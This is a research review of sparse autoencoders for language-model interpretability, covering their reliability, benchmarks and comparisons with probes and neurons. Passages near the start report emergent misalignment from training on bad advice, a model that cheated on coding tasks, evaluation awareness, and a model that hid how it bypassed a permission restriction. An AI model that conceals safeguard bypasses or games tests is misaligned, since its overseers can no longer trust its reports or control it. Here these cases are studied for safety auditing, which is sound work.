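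Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Some of these characters are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice would strengthen them and bring out their other behaviour too. Some independent support comes from a reasoning model that the team rewarded for wrong answers. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a role such as a "bad boy persona".

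No single latent reproduced the whole pattern of behaviour of any of the misaligned models. Strengthening the toxic persona latent led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while strengthening a latent for satire did lead to factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had higher activations on a latent for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

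The toxic persona latent may also give early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. Misaligned answers appeared once about 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad. The latent's activation had already risen substantially when 5 per cent of the data was bad and the models still scored zero on the test for malicious answers. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored zero on the same test. In both cases, though, the team already knew which latent to watch.

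The autoencoder mainly helped Wang and colleagues by suggesting an explanation they could test. They report that it gave them hypotheses immediately and that they made progress faster than with simpler methods. The causal evidence came from adding and subtracting directions, which doesn't require an autoencoder once the direction is known.

They also describe the case as relatively easy because the bad behaviour was common, other researchers had already discovered it, and a set of questions reliably produced it. To partly check how the method might work without such questions, the team compared activations only on the extra training data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 latents whose activations had increased most. Someone reading through those 100 might have noticed them, but would not have known which ones affected behaviour.

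### Use in safety testing

Anthropic has used these methods to examine its own models before release. Part of this work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only for that reason. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on that model, describes experiments that suppressed the internal representations of this awareness and measured how the model's behaviour changed. Some of the tests used honeypots, situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave.

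Anthropic tried using SAE latents, attribution graphs and activation oracles to investigate the behaviour of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of the model's activations during training, and investigations of cases where the model hid how it had bypassed a permission restriction or gained access to a correct answer.

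According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in that system card, Anthropic trained an autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through Mythos Preview's training. It then used gradients to find the latents that mattered most for an action, much as the earlier team had done for Sonnet's prediction about John. The latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Investigators can use these to find suspicious episodes and decide what to test, but an active latent with such a label doesn't prove that the model was deceiving anyone. The model might be reading about deception. *Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly warns, about its latents for lying, that a model can know about lies or be capable of lying without actually lying.

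Anthropic combines sparse autoencoders with other methods, so it is difficult to say how much the autoencoders contribute. The analysis of Mythos Preview also used directions for emotion concepts and a tool that puts activations into words. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from May and June 2026, highlights two further Anthropic methods. One is the natural language autoencoder, which translates a particular activation directly into a readable description, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives researchers a fixed set of latents to describe one by one. Researchers used it in the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 and found evaluation awareness that the model had not expressed in its output. They used the other, the Jacobian lens, to identify a small set of concepts that the model can put into words and uses in multi-step reasoning.

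Google DeepMind's interpretability team also wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and similar tools a lower priority, though it released the new collection for others to use. McDougall and colleagues note that a comprehensive set of autoencoders is expensive to train compared with probes or steering vectors (directions that researchers calculate for a specific property).

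## Do the latents belong to the network or to the autoencoder?

An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations well, using latents that people find easy to describe, and still divide those activations differently from how the network does. A latent belongs to the network if it matches a property that the network represents as a unit, and to the autoencoder if it results from the training method, the size of the dictionary or the random starting weights.

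Researchers don have a complete list of a real network's features, so they have to test indirectly whether latents belong to the network. They can train several autoencoders on the same network, using larger dictionaries or different starting weights, and check whether the same latents reappear, as they should if they reflect the network. They can also repeat the procedure with an untrained network or a partly random dictionary. If those latents score just as well, the scores are not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network learned.

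### Larger dictionaries and missing letters

Feature splitting, as seen in the San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, makes it unclear how many features a network has. According to a summary by Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues (2025) found that latents vary with dictionary size and argued that they are not canonical units of analysis.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, David Chanin and colleagues studied it with a spelling task, in which a latent should fire on every word that begins with a given letter. A latent for words beginning with S may fire on most of them but not on "short", because a latent for "short" encodes its first letter instead. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the pressure for sparsity when features often occur together.

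A small example shows how the pressure works. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, one for "begins with S" and one for the word "short". The word "snake" has the activation vector (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1). The table gives the latents' activations for two possible dictionaries.

| Dictionary | "snake" | "short" |
|---|---|---|
| S latent (1, 0) and "short" latent (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| S latent (1, 0) and merged latent (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 |

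Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly. For "short", the first needs two latents whose activations sum to 2, while the second needs one latent with an activation of 1.41. An L1 penalty and a limit on the number of active latents therefore both favour the second dictionary, in which the S latent does not activate on "short". The encoder can produce this pattern by giving the S latent a weight of 1 on the first dimension and −1 on the second.

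If two features each sometimes occur alone, a dictionary with only two latents has to contain both of their directions. That constraint doesn't apply here, because "short" never occurs without its first letter. The S latent therefore can stay inactive on some words that begin with S. Checking only the words that activate it won't reveal these mistakes, since all of those words do begin with S. The Arabic latent in the one-layer transformer, which missed some examples of the prefix "al-", may be a similar case.

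Nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries are one proposed remedy. If the smallest group of latents contains the S latent but not the merged one, that group has to reconstruct "short" on its own. Activating the S latent then cuts the group's squared error from 2 to 1, so the reconstruction loss favors keeping it active.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues credit this design with notable progress, but they still found absorption when they tested it. They trained nested dictionaries of 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and scored them on a test where higher scores mean less absorption. The Pythia dictionary scored 86.1 with 20 active latents per token and 97.4 with 160, which fits the idea that sparsity causes absorption.

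The paper's proposed remedy replaces 30 per cent of the tokens in the training text with "...", so that features occur together less predictably. The Pythia scores rose at all four levels of sparsity, from 86.1 to 88.5 at the sparsest. The Gemma scores rose from 90.8 to 94.6 with 20 active latents and from 97.4 to 98.8 with 40, but fell slightly with 80 and 160. The paper gives one score per setting, without repeated runs, so the smaller changes may be noise. It is also unclear why masking should help with spelling, because "short" begins with S whatever words surround it.

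More data does not reliably help either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionaries trained on a tenth or less of the usual data often showed less absorption than those trained on all of it.

### A different random start

The random starting weights affect dictionaries for language models, as they did for MNIST and DINOv2. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Only 30 per cent of the latents were common to different runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

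Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual latents recur across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. Every run received the same data in the same order. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. That threshold is well above chance, since a latent's best match among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.14.

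The average latent recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of runs, while another 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. The 75 per cent average is not comparable with the figure from Paulo and Belrose, who studied a larger dictionary on another model and applied a stricter rule that also used the encoder's directions.

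The unstable latents mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing random sets of stable latents with removing sets of unstable latents four times as large. Removing the unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and the predictions, even though the larger sets more than made up for how rarely unstable latents fire (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones). Automatic descriptions mentioned parts of words for 39 per cent of unstable latents and 11 per cent of stable ones.

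This suggests training several autoencoders and keeping the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea by pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and building a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

The sparsity rule also affects how often latents recur.

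| Rule | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

The newer rules reconstruct the activations better, but here they made the dictionary depend more on its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 autoencoders more stable than TopK ones. But stability alone doesn't make the L1 latents more faithful to the network. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, whether or not they match any features.

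Training on more data makes dictionaries more alike, up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They found the best one-to-one matching between each autoencoder's latents and the reference's, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same reference latent, with a similarity above 0.7 both times. The share rose from 2.2 per cent at 5 million vectors to 28.9 per cent at 50 million for BatchTopK autoencoders, and from 28.4 to 47.3 per cent for L1 autoencoders.

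Reconstruction came close to the reference much earlier, so good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether a dictionary has settled. Weakly matched latents could have unrelated meanings. One latent in a 5-million-vector dictionary responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its match in the reference responded to mathematical formatting and code.

The figures may even overstate the agreement. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matching latents have the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. Their experiment therefore tests the effect of more data, but probably not of different starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues tested both together, and the share of unstable latents stopped falling at about 8 per cent, even after training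 on 10 billion tokens.

### Features that need more than one direction

Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for the latents that don't recur. They found that the dimensions that captured most of the variation among the unstable directions in one run did almost as well for the unstable directions in other runs. Different autoencoders may therefore find the same region of activation space but divide it along different directions.

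By the paper's measure, the unstable directions occupied a region equivalent to 59 to 65 per cent of the model's dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. Two sets of directions that each cover about 60 per cent of a space will overlap considerably by chance, so the result is less striking than it first sounds.

An experiment with artificial data shows that the explanation is possible. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. Autoencoders found nearly all of the 80 in every run. The latents for the other 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs, although the autoencoders located the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 has the same cause.

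A network might use a plane because some properties need more than one direction. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that researchers now often treat features as low-dimensional subspaces, citing Engels and colleagues (2024) among others. The best-known example is the days of the week, which language models can represent as points around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday.

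Suppose the activations fill such a circle evenly. Three latents at 120 degrees to each other can reconstruct any point exactly, because every point is a non-negative combination of two neighbouring directions. Rotating all three by 10 degrees works equally well, so the random starting weights determine which set the autoencoder learns. If two runs learned different sets, a researcher who compared individual latents would conclude that the runs had found different features.

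The size of the dictionary matters too. If only one latent can be active at a time, seven latents spaced evenly around the circle leave an average of 6.5 per cent of the squared length unexplained, and fourteen leave 1.7 per cent. A larger dictionary would therefore divide the circle into narrower arcs, and a researcher could mistake these for new features. The curve detectors of InceptionV1, where orientation varies continuously, raise the same problem.

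The natural response is to examine latents in groups. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this in part, by showing that groups recurred where single latents did not. But researchers usually label, ablate and strengthen latents one at a time. For a circular feature, the results would then depend on which directions one autoencoder happened to learn.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

According to Gao and colleagues' formula, even an unlimited dictionary would leave part of GPT-4's activations unexplained. The reconstruction error of a real dictionary could contain features that the dictionary missed, in addition to noise and structure that a few directions can't express. Experiments that change one latent usually leave this error in place, so an unexplained part of the activation still contributes to the output.

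An autoencoder can have a small reconstruction error and still miss many features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance when the planted features differed in frequency. However, TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

The range of frequencies helps explain this. The most common features in the test appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, so at equal strength each contributed about 20,000 times as much to the variance. An autoencoder can miss thousands of rare features with little effect on its error. In a language model, the missed features might include many of the specific concepts researchers hope to find.

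### Latents from untrained networks

If a latent reflects something a network learned, it should disappear when that learning is removed. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one copy of each model, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In a second copy, they randomized everything except the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token. A third version was the model before training. As a control, they replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with random noise, drawn afresh each time the token appeared.

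They trained TopK autoencoders on all of these networks and had a language model describe 100 random latents from each dictionary. A language model then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in some passages activated the latent. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Many of the reconstruction measures were also similar. In smaller models such as Pythia-70M, the trained network had a clearer advantage.

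Heap and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for their result. Language is already sparse, since a word such as "serendipitous" appears rarely. A random transformer still gives each token a consistent starting vector, and its random layers may preserve much of this structure. A latent that fires on one word would then have an accurate description, even though training the transformer contributed nothing to it. The autoencoder would be describing the random network correctly, but a high score would not be evidence of learned computation.

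They used a toy model to test whether this is plausible. They compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the result through a small random network, whose outputs still had a sparse structure. They left open whether the same happens in transformers.

Heap and colleagues also calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and the spread did not grow with depth. Trained and random networks therefore have different latents, but average interpretability scores don't show this difference.

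Recurrence across runs also separates trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although automated scores could still be high. This result is an experimental reply to Heap and colleagues, but it has a possible weakness. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, too many for each to have its own latent among 16,384. If the random model's latents respond to single tokens, different runs may have covered different tokens. Latents could then fail to recur even though each one described something really in the activations.

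### Dictionaries with random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes the reverse experiment, in which the network is fully trained but part of the autoencoder stays random. With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random and the autoencoder learns only when to use each one. With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random direction, and training can adjust only the threshold and the direction that the latent writes back. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

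The table gives average scores for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

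The probing test measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a labelled property, such as a person's profession. Guessing scores 0.5. Among 73,728 latents, some will match a property by chance, which may explain why even random directions do well.

The editing test, RAVEL, measures whether editing latents can change one fact without disturbing others. For example, it replaces some of the latents' activations on "Paris" with those on "Tokyo", with the goal that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Because the latents to replace are selected through training, a good score shows that some combination of latents works, which may be true even if no single latent corresponds to a feature.

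Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of latents still scored above 0.7.

The paper's claim that the baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong, because the paper compares the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline does best on each test, and no single baseline matched it on every test. The frozen decoder lost a third of the explained variance and scored much lower on editing. Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a baseline. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20.

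The soft-frozen decoder, which came closest, is also less random than its name suggests. A required similarity of 0.8 to its starting point lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a similarity as high as 0.6 to that feature, so it may have learned a good deal. A test with a required similarity of 0.95, which lowers that limit to about 0.31, partly answers this objection. The autoencoder explained 69 per cent of the variance and still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

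The experimenters noticed that an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder behaved similarly early in training. After 5 per cent of its training, most of its directions were still close to their random starting points, yet it already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end. They suggest that much of the reconstruction comes from combining nearly random directions efficiently.

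TopK's success on planted features did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive. The paper presents its results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general. The trained dictionaries may contain real features, but their scores are weak evidence of this because partly random dictionaries can score nearly as well.

### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

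The tests used in these comparisons have problems too. Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the main collection of these tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, a dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's random seed. He used the variation in the scores to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

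| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.72 | 0.035 |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.76 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall editing score | 0.71 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.35 | 0.086 |

The probing scores in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* come from the version with fewer datasets. The trained autoencoder leads the frozen decoder by 0.72 to 0.69, but single runs must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so their similar scores may partly reflect an imprecise test. The editing gap, 0.72 to 0.55, is far larger than the noise. These comparisons are rough because the thresholds for a reliable difference come from another dictionary and the baseline scores are averages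 over three runs.

A test with low noise can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore also scored autoencoders at many points during training, on the assumption that scores on a good test should not fall as training proceeds. Two tests failed this check. In targeted probe perturbation, an experimenter ablates the latents that matter most for recognising one class and checks whether recognition of other classes gets worse. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is a man, and measures whether ablating latents can remove the bias. With 500 latents ablated, scores on both tests fell during training, as if untrained autoencoders were better. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal could even give worse autoencoders higher scores.

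Most of the other tests could not distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of a nested dictionary from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from training noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The other three were two forms of the larger probing test and the overall RAVEL score. If researchers compare two similar designs only once, on one of the weaker tests, any difference they find may come from the random starts rather than the designs.

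Chanin left the absorption test out of the study because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality. It is therefore still unknown whether the small gains from masking are reliable.

### Testing latents one at a time

Average scores can hide good latents among poor ones, so another reply is to test individual latents by their effects on the network. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) first used the weights to calculate which tokens each latent should promote, much as Bricken and colleagues had done for the Arabic latent. A latent passed if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's own embeddings, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models passed. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none passed in the early layers, but more than half did in the last.

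They then tested the predictions by ablation. In each of several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took 100 flagged latents, removed each one from a passage that activated it strongly, and measured the change in the logit of the token it promoted most. For comparison, they also removed an unflagged latent of matching size that was active at the same position. The flagged latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 for flagged latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

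The ablations confirm that these directions affect the output as the weights predict, but they are weaker evidence that the network uses each latent as a unit. Liu and Deng chose the flagged latents because their directions point towards particular tokens. Removing any such direction should change those tokens' scores, whether or not it came from an autoencoder. The method also reveals little about the other three quarters of the Gemma latents, which may have effects that do not show in single tokens. Liu and Deng study some of these through their effects on attention.

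Testing thousands of latents creates a statistical problem too, because some will seem related to any chosen property by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs to limit such false discoveries. For each latent, the method creates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no separate information about the property. A classifier then receives both the latents and the copies. For latent j, the result is

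Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the classifier's weight on the latent and β̃ⱼ is its weight on the copy. If a latent has no real connection to the property, its copy is just as likely to receive the larger weight, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active latents in a dictionary for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative and aiming to keep the expected share of false discoveries to 10 per cent. The method selected 129 latents with W of at least 0.158. At most 11 latents could have had a W of −0.158 or below for this selection to meet the target, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 0.1.

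Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, because a latent for dates or place names could be a real feature of Pythia without helping to classify film reviews. The 10 per cent limit also depends on modelling the distribution of the latents well. Enkhbayar used a bell curve, which is a poor fit for latents that are zero on most inputs.

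Even with a better model, knockoffs would test whether a latent is related to a label, not whether it is a feature of the network. A latent from a frozen random dictionary could pass if it carried information about sentiment. Enkhbayar's experiment used only one trained dictionary and one task, so it does not show how many random latents would pass.

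## Do sparse autoencoders do better than neurons, probes and other simple methods?

A latent can be useful without exactly matching a feature of the network, but even one that matches is of little use if a simpler method does the same job. The relevant alternative depends on the job. Researchers could trace how a model reaches an answer by following its neurons instead of latents. They could recognise a property they can already name by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read the property from the activations. They could change a model's behaviour by writing a prompt or by adding a direction calculated from examples to its activations.

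### Tracing a computation through neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for one of a network's behaviours. Researchers have often built circuits from latents because they expected circuits of neurons to be far too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests this expectation in Llama 3.1 8B, and the result depends on which part of the MLP one examines.

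Each MLP in this model has 14,336 neurons. A table of weights called the down projection combines their activations into 4,096 outputs, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies used these outputs as the baseline for SAEs, probably in part because some of the SAEs reconstructed the same outputs. But no activation function acts on each output separately, so their axes are not privileged, and each neuron's effect spreads over many of them. Suppose a neuron's outgoing direction has length 1 and equal weights, each of 1/64. A behaviour that depends only on this neuron would need one unit in a circuit of neurons, but 4,096 units in a circuit of outputs.

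The test behaviour was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The experimenters measured m, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects to estimate how much each unit affects m. The highest-ranked units formed the circuit. They then set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and ran the model on 40 new pairs. The circuit's faithfulness is

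(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m_full comes from the intact model and m_none from the model with every unit at its average. If these are 4 and 0, and the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. The experimenters also ran the reverse test, with the circuit's units at their averages and all the others intact. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the same fraction should then fall to 0.

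Using the neurons' activations instead of the MLP's outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of latents, but a better way of ranking the units removed this difference. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other. It averages the gradient of m over the steps and multiplies the average by the total change. This takes a separate calculation for each of the ten steps, and the results are noisy in deep models. The replacement, RelP, needs only one gradient. It holds the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and part of the activation function at their values on the actual sentence, which makes the rest of the calculation nearly linear. The experimenters used this simplification only to rank the units and tested the circuits on the original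 model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and the paper counts one neuron at two token positions as two units. Neurons are also more practical because they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. SAEs do leave an error, which their circuits could include as a unit even though it has no interpretation.

These results undermine the argument that only latents give small circuits, but they don't show that each neuron in a small circuit has a single meaning. A neuron that responded to plural subjects, French text and lists of chemicals would seem to detect only plurals, because the test sentences are all in simple English.

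In the paper's second example, too, neurons' effects don't always match their descriptions. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Circuit tracing found 257 neurons with a large effect, and the experimenters picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Strengthening or suppressing any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Yet one neuron in the group for saying "Austin" had the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the Dallas group responded mainly to Houston. Many other descriptions fitted better, and every description in the group for naming a capital included the word "capital". A neuron can therefore belong to a group that has the expected effect on this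 question even if its own description doesn't match the group's role. The circuits are also still too large for a person to interpret easily, according to the paper.

The evidence still tends to favour latents over neurons for interpretability, as in the blind ratings by Bricken and colleagues. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, that weakening units instead of removing them completely gave more precise control over a concept in SAEs than in the base model. Neurons may therefore work as well as latents for finding which parts of a model produce an answer, but latents may still be better for a readable list of what a layer represents.

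### Recognising a property from labelled examples

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE latents help with the task linear probes are used for, classifying text from a model's activations. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and kept the last token's activation vector at layer 20. They trained five standard types of classifier on these vectors as baselines, including logistic regression, which learns one weighted sum, and a small multilayer perceptron. The SAE probe was a logistic regression trained only on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They hoped that a small set of meaningful latents would keep the classifier from learning accidental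 patterns.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. They imitated a practitioner who tries every method, picks the one that does best on separate validation data, and only then looks at its test score. Choosing among the many SAE probes by test score would have made them look better than they are. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than when SAE probes were left out. Adding options can lower the test score because it gives more chances to pick a method that was merely lucky on the validation data.

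Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help more when the training data is poor. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as unbalanced as 5 to 95 per cent, and wrong labels on up to half of the examples, and found no meaningful average improvement at any setting. SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples. One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. "Mentions of living rooms" therefore described the latent well in English but was too broad a description overall.

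Google DeepMind's Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a similar failure on a safety task in a 2025 post on negative results for SAEs. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on different kinds of prompts from those in the training data. SAE probes did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and took little compute. In a discussion that interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied to the forum LessWrong, a member of the DeepMind team called the gap "major". He said the team's decision to reduce its work on SAEs also reflected failures on other tasks, such as removing knowledge from a model, and known problems such as absorption.

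### Why the probing results disagree

Some earlier tests favoured SAE probes, and weak baselines explain part of the disagreement. In a 2024 study with a single dataset, Anthropic researchers found SAE probes slightly ahead. They represented each prompt by every latent's highest activation on any token, and built the baseline the same way from each axis of the model's own activations. Taking the maximum works well for a latent, which stays at zero until its property appears, but it makes a weak baseline because an ordinary axis carries a mixture of properties on every token.

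Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline for properties that may appear anywhere in a text. Its output is

Σₜ aₜ(xₜ·v),

where xₜ is the activation vector on token t, v is a learned direction for the property, and aₜ is the weight on that token. The weights add up to 1, and each is proportional to exp(xₜ·q), where q is another learned direction. Training thus finds both which tokens matter and what to read from them. On 60 of the datasets, the share on which SAE probes won depended heavily on the comparison.

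| SAE probe uses | Baseline uses | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| highest activation on any token | last token | 19.6% |
| either, chosen on validation data | last token or learned token weights, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The SAE probe looked much better when only it had access to the whole text, but more than half of its wins disappeared when the baseline had access too. Lamsiyah and colleagues find a similar weakness in another study with positive results, which compared SAE classifiers for Gemma with last-token baselines. They caution that the studies also differ in data, models and ways of choosing latents, so the baselines may not explain the whole disagreement.

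Some objections concern the fairness of the negative tests. *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection*, a page by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that earlier evaluations mostly used clean labels and test data much like the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues did test wrong labels and altered test data, but they had only eight altered datasets, and they flipped labels at random, which may be easier to handle than the systematic errors in real data. A comment on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* objects to using one layer for every task. If the model represents a concept with a few directions at another layer, using the wrong layer hurts a probe limited to a few latents more than a probe that can use the whole activation vector.

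Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. A linear probe has labels and can use any direction in the activations. The latents are computed from those same activations and leave some information out, so they could help only by ruling out bad solutions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, partly random dictionaries scored close to trained ones on a probing test, so a good score does not require good latents.

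The DeepMind team member replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result, but that such a large gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concept. He acknowledged that "harmful intent" might not be a single concept for the model. Another commenter built on this, suggesting that the model's concept of harm might match the benchmark's labels on most prompts but not all. An SAE that found this concept would describe the model correctly but still be worse at detecting harmful prompts than a probe trained on the labels. The living-room latent may be another example, if the model represents the English phrase separately.

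### Changing what a model writes

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares methods for making a model write about a chosen concept and for detecting that concept in text. On Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, prompting was the most reliable way to make the model write about the concept, and retraining was a close second. Simple statistics of the activations detected the concept best. Sparse autoencoders did worse than these methods on both tasks.

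For steering, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on how well it follows the instruction, and on how well it includes the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept),

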